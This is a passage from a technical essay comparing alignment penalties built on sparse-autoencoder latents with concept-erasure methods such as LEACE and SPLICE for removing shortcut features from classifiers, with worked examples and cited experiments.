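The reported F1 of 50.4% is therefore impossible on these queries, as are the figures for every trained baseline. The numbers would fit if "accuracy" meant the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless queries, but the paper does not define it that way. The ranking of the methods may still be right, since the problem affects all the trained classifiers.

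The diagnosis result is weaker evidence. The full method beats label smoothing by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points given the variation between runs. The accuracies in the paper fit a test set of 104 conversations. If that is the size, the method classifies two or three more conversations correctly per run than label smoothing does.

Even a reliable gain in diagnosis would be weak evidence that the classifier had stopped relying on shortcuts. The training and test conversations come from the same source, so removing a shortcut would tend to lower the score. A gain would more likely come from ordinary regularisation, which keeps a classifier with 4,096 weights from fitting the noise in a few hundred examples.

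### Ordinary regularisation as an explanation

Two of the baselines, spectral regularisation and the ridge penalty, should produce the same range of classifiers as their strengths vary. Wu and colleagues' classifier has a single weight vector, whose largest singular value is its length, ‖*w*‖, so both methods penalise that length. Yet spectral regularisation scored 2.1 points higher on toxicity and 2.3 points higher on reward modelling, presumably because Wu and colleagues tuned its strength by hand but tried three strengths for the ridge penalty. In reward modelling, this gap is more than twice the full method's lead of 1.0 point.

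The alignment penalty may act partly as a ridge penalty, depending on how many latents the judge flagged. As explained earlier, if the list includes 4,096 linearly independent vectors, no non-zero *w* is perpendicular to all of them. Wu and colleagues do not report how many latents they flagged. After fine-tuning, between 40,480 and 53,351 latents were active on each task's data, so flagging 8% to 10% of them could be enough to reach 4,096. The true share could easily be higher, because most features of a text have nothing to do with toxicity. For example, one latent that the judge rated irrelevant responds only to the word "According".

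The paper also gives two different rules for flagging. The rule in the main text flags every latent with a clear meaning that did not get a "Yes" for relevance, while the rule in the appendix flags only those rated below "Probably". The rules therefore differ on whether the penalty applies to latents rated "Probably", and there could be many of these.

If the flagged vectors span the whole space, the penalty can no longer single out classifiers that ignore all the unwanted features. It becomes a norm, a measure of the length of *w* that counts some directions more heavily than others. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, the flagged vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the core feature's pattern is (0, 1). The penalty is then

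|*w*₁| + |0.6*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂|

The penalty is 1.6 for a classifier with weights (1, 0) and 0.8 for one with weights (0, 1). It is still lower for the core feature, but every classifier with non-zero weights now has some penalty, including one that uses only the core feature.

How much a norm of this kind favours the core feature depends on how unevenly the flagged vectors are spread. For *k* random vectors of length 1 in *D* dimensions,

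Σ|*w*·*v*ⱼ| ≈ *k* √(2/(π*D*)) ‖*w*‖

If *k* is 10,000 and *D* is 4,096, the left-hand side typically varies by less than 1% as the direction of *w* changes. A penalty on 10,000 random directions is therefore practically a penalty on the length of *w*. Flagged latents are not random directions, and a judge that leaves task-relevant latents unflagged makes the flagged directions less evenly distributed, but the paper doesn't show how uneven they are.

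If the flagged vectors span the space, the absolute-value penalty is a norm on *w*, and the best *w* is exactly zero once β exceeds some finite value. The reward model still worked well at β = 6, so either the vectors did not span the space or β was still too small to make *w* zero.

A control with random latents would help settle the question. The designer would penalise the same number of latents, chosen at random from the same autoencoder, and tune β in the same way. If this worked as well as penalising the flagged latents, the judge's choices would have contributed nothing. Wu and colleagues do not report such a control. Păduraru and colleagues ran one for their concepts on CivilComments, where the choice of concepts accounted for nearly all the gain.

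*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for this control. It compares fully trained autoencoders with random baselines, in which the encoder or decoder stayed frozen. When a probe could use five latents, the baselines came within 3–8% of the trained autoencoders. Latents can therefore be useful for classification even if training has found few meaningful features.

Wu and colleagues report only overall performance, so their results do not show how much the classifier relies on the unwanted features. A more direct test would compare the classifier's scores on pairs of queries that differ only in an unwanted feature, for example wording that does not affect intent. This would show whether the penalty reduces the difference in scores, and whether penalising random latents reduces it as much.

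### Subtracting latents is not a projection

Wu and colleagues see the poor results of subtraction alone as evidence that removing unwanted features from the input isn't enough, because other features still carry their influence. Their subtraction, however, does not fully remove the features. It replaces each embedding with

*x*₊ = *x* − Σ max(0, *x*·*v*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the flagged latents. A projection would remove the whole component along each flagged vector, but this formula changes nothing when *x*·*v*ⱼ is negative. Suppose that the component along a flagged vector of length 1 is 1 in texts with the feature and −1 in texts without it. After subtraction, the components are 0 and −1. The gap has halved, but a linear classifier can still separate the two kinds of text perfectly, and doubling its weight along the vector restores the feature's full influence.

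Overlapping latents cause a second problem. If two flagged vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8, and an embedding equals the first one, the formula subtracts the first vector once and the second 0.8 times, leaving −0.8 times the second. The feature is still readable from the embedding, but with its sign reversed. Such overlaps are bound to be common with thousands of flagged latents.

The subtraction adds little once the penalty is strong. The classifier's score on the altered embedding is

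*w*·*x*₊ = *w*·*x* − Σ max(0, *x*·*v*ⱼ)(*w*·*v*ⱼ)

If the penalty brings every *w*·*v*ⱼ to zero, the last term disappears, and the score is the same as without subtraction. Any benefit of the full method would then come from the penalty. Wu and colleagues did not test the penalty without subtraction, so the table doesn't show whether subtraction helps at the strengths they used.

### How well a language model can judge latents

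Many of the GPT-4o-mini judgements that Wu and colleagues print look sensible. For toxicity, the model rated one latent relevant because its top spans are requests for a boss's or a senator's home address. It rated another irrelevant because its spans are about Crazy Glue, painted fingernails and dried-out materials.

Others are more doubtful. In the reward-modelling task, one latent's top spans mention a Japanese mayonnaise, two video games, a George Harrison song and Tina Turner's autobiography. GPT-4o-mini summarised these as references to diverse cultural items and rated the latent as relevant to helpfulness. A simpler reading is that the latent responds to titles and product names, which would hardly be relevant. Current language models are far more capable, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes.

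A better judge would still see only the texts that activate a latent most, and a plausible description of those texts is weak evidence that the latent represents anything real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The random copy had learned nothing about language, but automatic descriptions of its latents could still score highly when a language model used them to predict where the latents would activate.

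A latent's description can also be accurate about when the latent activates but wrong about what its vector does. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested this by steering, which meant adding a latent's vector to the internal state of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, while it generated text. A stronger model then judged whether the output had moved towards the concept in the latent's description. Steering succeeded in only 6.3% of 900 trials, and the correlation between the quality of a latent's description and steering success was only 0.06.

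Like steering, the alignment penalty assumes that moving an embedding along the vector changes the feature named in the description. If it doesn't, the penalty reduces reliance on something else. Adding a penalty on the autoencoder's own weights during training raised the success rate to 13.0% and the correlation to 0.14. The rates may well be higher in larger models, where features are often easier to separate. A designer can check a flagged latent's vector against edited texts, as with any other estimated direction.

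Another approach selects features by their role in the classifier's mistakes. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. They split the network's internal activations into a small set of concepts, and for each misclassified image they moved the activations a step in the direction that reduced the loss. If a concept tended to appear when this step corrected a waterbird mistaken for a landbird, and to disappear when it corrected the opposite mistake, they treated the concept as a likely shortcut. The reasoning is that a misclassified waterbird already has the features of a waterbird, so it more likely lacks the watery background.

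On the bird task, concepts with high scores mostly corresponded to backgrounds. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender was the shortcut, the gain was up to 10.4 points, although the concepts only partly matched gender.

For a linear classifier with logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the embedding is (*p* − *y*)*w*, where *p* is the predicted probability, *y* is the label (0 or 1) and *w* is the classifier's weight vector. The correcting step therefore moves every misclassified embedding along *w*, and the method identifies latents that this movement switches on or off. It needs a labelled set with enough mistakes caused by the shortcut. If the shortcut and label agree throughout the data, such mistakes are rare, but a language-model judge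 can still flag a latent from its description.

### Stability across training runs

If a sparse autoencoder found the true features of a language model, training it again from a different random starting point should produce mostly the same features. In 2026, three teams measured how similar the features were by comparing the decoder vectors of latents from separate runs. They counted two latents as a match if their vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more, though Jedryszek and Crook also set stricter conditions.

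Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting point. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of the latents in a given run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Latents were more stable when fewer were active at a time. With 32 active, the shares were 62% and 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off and was still about 8% after ten billion tokens.

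*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) compared three runs on Pythia-70M after a billion tokens of training. The share of latents that were stable, meaning they had a match in both of the other runs, was 64.2% with 64 active latents, 55.7% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. Stable latents and their matches tended to activate on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower settings, so these matches are unlikely to be geometric coincidences.

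Jedryszek and Crook found far less agreement on the same model and layer. They required a one-to-one match in which both the encoder and decoder vectors agreed, and fewer than 2% of latents met this condition across three runs. Even when they compared only decoder vectors, fewer than 10% matched. Their penalty on the autoencoder's weights raised the strict match rate to about 35% of the surviving latents, but with 40 active latents it left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents in use. The two teams' autoencoders differed in size and training, so stability evidently depends heavily on the training setup as well as on how it is defined.

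None of these figures applies directly to Wu and colleagues' autoencoder. Its 20 active latents should make it more stable, but its size and relatively short pre-training, on 113 million tokens repeated five times, may make it less so. In Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share rose substantially with more training.

Many unstable latents respond to superficial features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Other unstable latents responded to capital letters or punctuation. A judge is likely to flag such latents as irrelevant to toxicity or diagnosis, so the list of unwanted directions may contain a disproportionate number of latents that another run would not reproduce.

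The damage may be limited, because the unstable latents were much more reproducible as a group than individually. Their vectors from one run lay largely in the same lower-dimensional subspace as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs divide the same region of the embedding space differently, and they reproduced this behaviour with artificial data. They do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

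If that explanation is right, a squared penalty is less sensitive to this kind of instability than the absolute-value penalty that Wu and colleagues used. This is because a squared penalty on perpendicular directions depends only on the subspace they span. Suppose one run covers a plane with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another covers it with the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees. For a classifier with weights (1, 0), the squared penalty is 1 in both cases, while the absolute-value penalty is 1 in the first case and √2 in the second.

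Neither form helps if the judge's decisions also change. One training run might represent mentions of mosques with a single latent that the judge flags. Another might split them between two latents with less obvious meanings, and the judge might flag only one. A designer could train several autoencoders and check whether their flagged latents lead to similar classifiers.

Lim and colleagues offer a check that takes less compute. They used six statistics from a single run to predict whether a latent was stable, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close the latent's vector was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur. Restricting the penalty to latents that are likely to be stable would make the list more reproducible, but it would also remove from it some surface features that a classifier might use as shortcuts.

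Sparse autoencoders also tend to merge general features into more specific ones, a problem known as absorption. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may come to cover only short words that start with S. A latent can therefore miss part of a category even when its top ten spans seem to cover all of it. In the paper, replacing 30% of the words in the training text with dots reduced absorption somewhat, because it broke up combinations of features that usually occur together.

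A designer could also train the classifier on the latents' activations instead of the embedding. Each latent would then be a column that the designer could delete, like a hand-built feature. The evidence on how well such classifiers generalise is mixed. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report that latents outperformed the raw embeddings on their classification tasks, and that toxicity detection carried over to other languages. But Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that probes on raw embeddings did better than probes on latents on eight datasets that differed from the training data, with or without their improvement to training. The alignment penalty avoids some of this risk because the classifier still receives the whole embedding, including any core evidence that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

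### A test on chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues used latents in a way that depends less on any individual vector. They trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, which is clearly visible in the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers made the drain a perfect predictor of pneumothorax in their 1,152 training images, half of which showed both and half neither. The linear classifier used 768-number embeddings from RAD-DINO, a fixed image model trained on X-rays.

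They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on RAD-DINO's representations and kept the 120 latents that best separated images with pneumothorax from images without it. Under perfect confounding, this list should include latents for both the disease and the drain. Wu and colleagues did not filter latents this way, so their list could include latents that do not predict the label, which the classifier was unlikely to use.

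A current language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged each of the 120 latents from the five training images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. Fel and colleagues tried two sets of instructions:

- The first told the model that every patient with pneumothorax in the training data had a drain, and asked how specifically the highlighted region showed a tube, drain, catheter or line. Fel and colleagues kept 24 latents with a score of at least 8 out of 10.
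- The second did not mention drains. It asked whether the region showed something that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax but that a classifier could exploit. This produced 38 latents, 18 of which were also among the 24. Besides drains, they responded to electrodes, text printed on the image and image borders.

Fel and colleagues used the activations of these latents to score 600 other images for signs of the shortcut, and paired high-scoring with low-scoring images that had the same diagnosis. They then computed a subspace from the differences between the paired images' embeddings, as the previous section described. Because the penalty uses this subspace rather than the latents' own vectors, a badly estimated vector does no direct harm as long as the latents activate on roughly the right images. An eight-dimensional subspace also leaves 760 dimensions unpenalised, so the penalty cannot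 become a norm on all the weights.

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same classifier trained on data with equal numbers in all four combinations of disease and drain reached 56.0%. With the penalty on eight directions, several versions of the method matched or exceeded the balanced classifier, including the gradient penalty, which for a linear classifier is the same as the alignment penalty. The second set of instructions worked about as well as the first, so the judge's instructions did not need to identify the shortcut.

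A comparison with labelled data supports the choice of latents. Fel and colleagues also computed the drain's direction from images labelled for drains and scaled it to length 1. Its projection onto either of the eight-dimensional subspaces had a length of about 0.98, so each subspace obtained using the latents contained nearly all of the labelled direction.

The test set is too small to show whether the penalty did better than balanced data. It contains 100 patients, 25 in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. An accuracy of 56% in a group of 25 has a standard error of about ten points. The gap between ordinary and balanced training corresponds to about six patients. Averaging over three training runs does not reduce this uncertainty if every run uses the same patients.

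The procedure also needed drain labels, although the judge didn't see them. Selecting the 600 images used to estimate the subspace required these labels, because each diagnosis group contained equal numbers of images with and without a drain. Choosing the number of directions and the other settings required drain labels for another 100 patients. A designer who doesn't know the shortcut would have neither the balanced images nor the group labels. The experiment shows that a language model can pick out latents that lead to the right subspace, but it doesn't show that the whole method works when the shortcut is unknown.

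## Penalising a direction compared with erasing it

The alignment penalty changes the weights of one classifier and leaves the embeddings unchanged. Concept erasure changes the embeddings so that no linear classifier can predict the unwanted feature from them. The designer then trains an ordinary classifier on the changed embeddings. Under certain conditions, the two methods produce the same classifier.

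The goal of erasure is linear guardedness. Embeddings linearly guard a feature *N* if no linear classifier can predict *N* from them with a lower average loss than a constant prediction, whichever convex loss the designer uses. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this holds exactly when

Cov(*x*, *N*) = 0

so that every coordinate of the embedding is uncorrelated with the feature. If the feature is either present or absent, this means that texts with it and texts without it have the same mean embedding.

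Equal means are enough because, for a convex loss, replacing each embedding with the mean of its group cannot raise a classifier's average loss. If the two means are equal, the classifier gives every text the same score after the replacement, so it did no better than a constant on the original embeddings.

Guardedness also makes every linear classifier's score uncorrelated with the feature, which is the zero-correlation condition described earlier. It guarantees nothing about nonlinear classifiers.

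### Four ways to erase a feature

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe to detect the feature, removes the component along the probe's weights from every embedding, and repeats this with new probes. On vectors for individual words, a linear probe could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. After those rounds, a small neural network could still tell them apart with 85.0% accuracy.

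INLP needs many rounds partly because each round removes the direction of a filter, which usually differs from the direction of the feature's pattern. In the earlier example, a mention of Islam had the pattern (1, 0) and a filter proportional to (1, −0.8). After the filter's direction is removed, a threshold on what remains still detects the mention 60% of the time.

Three later methods need only one step. For a feature with two values, each replaces *x* with

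*x*′ = *x* − (*g*·(*x* − *m*))*v*

Here *m* is the mean embedding, *v* is the direction to delete, and *g* is a vector with *g*·*v* = 1 that determines how much of *v* to subtract from each text. Fel and colleagues show that the result guards the feature only if *v* is parallel to the difference of means. The choice of *g* is free, and it is where the methods differ:

- Mean projection uses *g* = *v*/‖*v*‖², which removes the ordinary perpendicular component along *v*. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one such projection guarded gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) is the same method for a two-valued feature, and deletes several directions for a feature with more values.
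- LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes *g* proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*, the filter. It subtracts the pattern by the amount that the filter detects. Of all linear maps that guard the feature, this one changes the embeddings least on average.
- SPLICE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, also requires *g*·Cov(*x*, *y*) = 0, where *y* is the task label. The covariance between embedding and label then stays as it was. Subject to that, SPLICE changes the embeddings as little as possible.

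In the two-feature example, the difference of means is proportional to (0.8, 1). If *r* is the core feature minus 0.8 times the shortcut, the erased embeddings are (0.61*r*, −0.49*r*) with mean projection, (*r*, 0) with LEACE and (2.78*r*, 2.22*r*) with SPLICE. Each method keeps only *r*. SPLICE has to enlarge it because most of the original covariance with the label lay along the deleted direction.

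Under perfect confounding, Cov(*x*, *y*) is parallel to the difference of means. If the designer computes that difference from the training data, SPLICE has no solution, and after mean projection or LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant.

### The same classifier after refitting

A classifier can produce the same scores from any of the three erased embeddings above, because all three carry only *r*. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general.

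**Theorem.** Suppose two projections delete the same subspace, and a linear classifier is fitted to the embeddings from each by minimising a loss that depends only on the scores and labels and has a unique minimiser. Then the two classifiers make identical predictions.

**Proof for a single direction.** A classifier with weights θ on the erased embeddings gives the score

θ·*x*′ = (θ − (θ·*v*)*g*)·*x* + constant

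so it acts on the original embeddings with the weights *w* = θ − (θ·*v*)*g*. Since *g*·*v* = 1, these satisfy *w*·*v* = 0. Conversely, any *w* with *w*·*v* = 0 is available by setting θ = *w*. Whatever *g* is, training therefore chooses the best classifier among those with *w*·*v* = 0. ∎

The argument also applies to the alignment penalty, which Holstege and colleagues do not discuss. As λ grows without limit, training with the penalty also yields the best classifier on the original embeddings with *w*·*v* = 0, which is the same classifier that all three projections give. In the two-feature example, this classifier has weights (0.265, −0.212) and the 62% average accuracy reported earlier for zero correlation.

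The requirement of a unique minimiser may not be met when there are fewer training texts than coordinates. Many weight vectors then fit the labels equally well, and which one training reaches can depend on the optimiser, its starting point and the choice of projection.

### Ridge penalties

A ridge penalty breaks the equivalence because it acts on θ, the weights for the erased embeddings, and the same scores can require a longer θ after one projection than after another. In the two-feature example, the ridge penalty for producing the score *r* is 1.64 units after mean projection, 1 after LEACE and 0.08 after SPLICE. Mean projection still matches the infinite alignment penalty when a ridge penalty is added, because it is the limit of shrinking the embeddings along *v*, but LEACE and SPLICE generally do not.

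Holstege and colleagues measured the effect on Bias in Bios, a public collection of short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The task was to tell professors from people in other professions, with gender as the feature to erase. Half the biographies in the training data were of professors. They varied the share of men among the professors and of women among the rest from 50% to 90%. The test data had no association between gender and profession.

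In one experiment, BERT was trained on 75,000 biographies, gender was erased from its final embeddings, and a logistic regression was refitted with a ridge penalty. As the association between gender and the label grew stronger, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL, both on average and in the worst group. At 90%, LEACE reduced the squared length of the covariance between embedding and label to 7% of its original value and SAL reduced it to 0.1%, while SPLICE preserved it by design. A second experiment, which erased language from embeddings of toxic comments in three languages, gave similar results.

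When the researchers lowered the ridge penalty far enough, the difference between the methods on Bias in Bios disappeared, as the theorem predicts. The other projections had therefore kept all the linear information that SPLICE kept, but SPLICE let a regularised classifier use it with smaller weights.

### Erasure without refitting

Sometimes the designer cannot refit a trained classifier. Feeding erased embeddings to a classifier with weights *w* is equivalent to changing its weights to *w* − (*w*·*v*)*g*, so the result depends heavily on the choice of *g*. In the two-feature example, ordinary training gives the weights (0.265, 0.588), and erasure changes them as follows.

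| Method | Weights after erasure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (−0.126, 0.100) | 38% |
| LEACE | (0.265, −0.212) | 62% |
| SPLICE | (2.042, −1.634) | 62% |

Mean projection reverses the sign of the core weight, so the classifier does worse than guessing. LEACE gives exactly the weights that refitting would have given, as it does for every classifier trained with squared loss and no ridge penalty. Such a classifier has weights Σ⁻¹Cov(*x*, *y*), and LEACE subtracts the multiple of Σ⁻¹*v* that gives the least-squares solution subject to *w*·*v* = 0. SPLICE gives the right direction but scores almost eight times as large, which would make the predicted probabilities overconfident.

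Holstege and colleagues also ran the methods on all 28 professions in Bias in Bios. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of men and the share of women in a profession whom the classifier classifies correctly.

| Method | Accuracy, not refitted | Gap, not refitted | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
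| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

Without refitting, SAL lowers accuracy by about three points, and the other two methods barely lower it. After refitting, the accuracies are indistinguishable, even though this classifier had a ridge penalty. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender is too weakly associated with most of the 28 professions for the choice of projection to matter.

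None of the methods closes much of the gap. Belrose and colleagues reduced it more by applying LEACE to an unmodified BERT, where the gap fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 15.8 points. Guardedness equalises the average scores of men and women over the whole dataset, but it doesn't limit the gap between them within a profession, which is what is measured here. A very strong alignment penalty along the same direction should leave a gap close to that of the refitted classifier.

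Refitting is also impractical when the "classifier" is the last layer of a language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" depended on stereotypes and how much they depended on factual gender, as in "waitress". All three projections removed nearly all of the influence of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds by 15.7 before erasure, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE overshot the original value, as it did in the two-feature example.

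### Finite penalties

Erasure has no equivalent of a moderate λ, which matters most when the estimated direction is contaminated. In the two-feature example, a moderate penalty along the contaminated direction worked well but an infinite one worked badly, and erasing that direction and refitting gives the same result as the infinite penalty. Even without the counterexamples needed to tune λ, a moderate penalty gives some protection against a wrong direction.

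### Erasing the core feature by mistake

Critics of erasure have long worried that it removes more than the unwanted feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, traced this problem in INLP to its probes. They considered a favourable case in which the unwanted and core features occupy separate coordinates, and a probe could detect the unwanted feature perfectly from its own coordinates alone. Even then, a probe trained to maximise its margin puts some weight on the core feature if that feature also separates the probe's two classes among the examples closest to the boundary. It does so because a little of this weight moves those examples further from the boundary.

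Suppose the probe for the shortcut has weights (0.6, 0.8) on the core feature and the shortcut, and the designer already has a classifier with the ideal weights (1, 0). Projecting out the probe's direction changes the classifier's weights to (0.64, −0.48), so a classifier that ignored the shortcut now gives it a negative weight. A second round, with a probe along the remaining direction, would reduce both weights to zero.

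Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage in experiments on language inference, sentiment, tweets and synthetic text. INLP removed more of the core feature as the correlation between the label and the unwanted feature grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. Classifiers that had not used the unwanted feature before INLP either began to use it or became less accurate.

This criticism applies only partly to LEACE, which does not train a probe and deletes no more directions than guardedness requires. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's embeddings by removing 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still beat guessing. But for a two-valued feature, LEACE deletes one direction, the difference of means, which contains part of the core feature's pattern whenever the data are confounded. SPLICE preserves the covariance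 with the label but deletes the same direction, so by Holstege and colleagues' theorem it cannot help a classifier that is refitted without a ridge penalty.

Erasing a direction can still reduce a classifier's performance substantially, as in an experiment on chest X-rays. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. As in Fel and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the task was to detect pneumothorax and the shortcut was the chest drain. About 88% of images with a drain showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. On embeddings from RAD-DINO, LEACE reduced a refitted linear classifier's AUC from 0.907 to 0.731. SPLICE differed from LEACE by at most 0.009 for refitted linear classifiers, close to the theorem's prediction.

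Part of that loss is desirable, because the test images had the same association between tubes and disease, and a classifier that stops using tubes should do worse on them. However, the AUC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 on images without tubes alone, where the shortcut could not have helped. LEACE had therefore made core evidence harder for a linear classifier to use. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021 overall, so most of the evidence was still in the embeddings in nonlinear form.

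Some such loss is unavoidable. Let β be the share of positive labels among examples with the unwanted feature minus the share among those without it. Suppose a classifier's average score depends only on the label and is higher by *D* for positive examples. Its average score then differs by β*D* between examples with and without the feature. Guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so *D* must be zero whenever β is not. In that case, a linear classifier on guarded embeddings can be informative only if its average score also varies with the feature among examples with the same label.

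He and colleagues changed the direction instead of the projection. Their version of LEACE computes the difference of means separately for each label and deletes the resulting directions (at most two). With this version, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.865 overall and 0.854 on images without tubes. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it clearly outperformed LEACE only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

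In the two-feature example, this method deletes the shortcut's true pattern, (0, 1). But when the label depends on both features, it has the same weakness as other methods that compare examples within a label.

After this kind of erasure, a probe can still detect the shortcut from the core feature, because the two are correlated. Edited pairs are therefore a better test of whether the shortcut has been removed than a probe's failure to detect it, since they show whether the score still changes when only the shortcut changes.

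### Choosing between the two

When the direction is correct, erasure and the penalty work about equally well. On Fel and colleagues' perfectly confounded bird images, three erasure methods (mean projection, LEACE and INLP) roughly matched the seven penalties. The penalties' worst-group accuracy was above 95% with a linear classifier and above 94% with a nonlinear one. Neither approach had to discard evidence about the birds, because the background direction came from paired images.

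The original background detector worked as well on the embeddings after training with a penalty as it did before, whereas erasure reduced its performance almost to chance. This difference matters if a designer needs the feature for something else. For example, a moderation team might use the same embeddings to find comments that mention Islam and check the classifier's error rate on them.

For a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, erasure can also leave the original embeddings intact. The designer can give the classifier an erased copy or fold the projection into the classifier's weights. Penalising has an advantage when erasure would leave other users, or later layers of the same model, with only the erased version.

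Erasure is better when the designer does not control how others train their classifiers. If a hospital erases a direction from its embeddings before sharing them, no linear classifier that a recipient trains on them can rely on that direction. An alignment penalty protects only the classifier trained with it. LEACE also suits a classifier already in use, since the designer can correct it with only the direction and the embeddings' mean and covariance matrix.

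The penalty is preferable to erasure when the designer trains the classifier and either is unsure of the direction or wants to reduce, but not eliminate, reliance on it. The penalty can also apply to only some classes, whereas erasing the direction from an embedding removes it for every class.

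## When a correlated feature is a harmful shortcut and when it is useful evidence

The alignment penalty and concept erasure both start from a list of unwanted features, so the designer has to decide which features to include. A feature that predicts the label can be harmful if its link to the label changes after deployment, because relying on it then causes errors. It can also be harmful if a law, a policy or a moral principle forbids the classifier from using it, however well it predicts the label.

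Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out why researchers object to correlations they call "spurious". In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data, and in 28%, that using it would be socially or ethically harmful. Some papers gave both reasons, and only 4% relied on a causal definition. The difference between the first two reasons matters because accuracy in deployment determines whether a classifier should use a feature that may be unreliable, but if using the feature would be harmful, it only measures how much accuracy is lost by not using it.

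### The break-even point

In the two-feature example, the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. Suppose it agrees in a share *q* of deployed cases and nothing else changes. The accuracies are then as follows.

| | Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 11.1% |
| Infinite penalty | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Relying on the shortcut gains *G* = 15.8 points when it agrees with the label and loses *L* = 73.1 points when it does not. The two classifiers are equally accurate when *qG* = (1 − *q*)*L*, which gives

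*q** = *L*/(*L* + *G*) = 73.1/88.9 = 82%

The unpenalised classifier is more accurate when agreement is above 82%, and the fully penalised one is more accurate when it is below. Agreement in the training data is only eight points above this threshold, so a modest drop reverses the ranking.

The threshold is close to 84% because the unpenalised classifier nearly always follows the shortcut. Its accuracy is therefore roughly *q*, and it is more accurate than the penalised one when the shortcut alone is a better guide than the core feature alone. Better core evidence therefore raises the threshold. Halving the standard deviation of the noise in the core feature raises it to 88%, and doubling the standard deviation lowers it to 69%.

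The break-even point also changes when some errors matter more than others. If errors on the disagreeing cases matter three times as much, perhaps because they mainly affect one religious group, 3*L* replaces *L* and the break-even point becomes 93%.

A moderate penalty often beats both extremes:

| Agreement in deployment | No penalty | λ = 1 | Infinite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 93% | 84% |
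| 90% | 91% | 92% | 84% |
| 82% | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| 70% | 73% | 86% | 84% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 20% | 69% | 84% |

The most accurate classifier for a given *q* gives the shortcut ½ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) times the weight of the core feature. That ratio is zero only at *q* = 50%, so some reliance on the shortcut is nearly always optimal if the designer knows *q*. The case for a very strong penalty depends on not knowing *q*, or on expecting it to vary. A fixed classifier's accuracy is linear in *q*, so variation between forums doesn't change the overall average as long as the mean of *q* stays the same. But in a forum where *q* is 10%, the classifier is wrong four times out of five.

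### Estimating agreement in deployment

To use the formula, a designer needs both classifiers' accuracies on cases where shortcut and label agree and on cases where they disagree, which requires labelled counterexamples. The designer also needs to estimate *q*. With 200 labelled texts from deployment, an estimate near 82% has a standard error of 2.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 82% from 70% but not from 80%. The formula also assumes that *G* and *L* stay the same in deployment, which they may not if the deployed texts are harder to classify.

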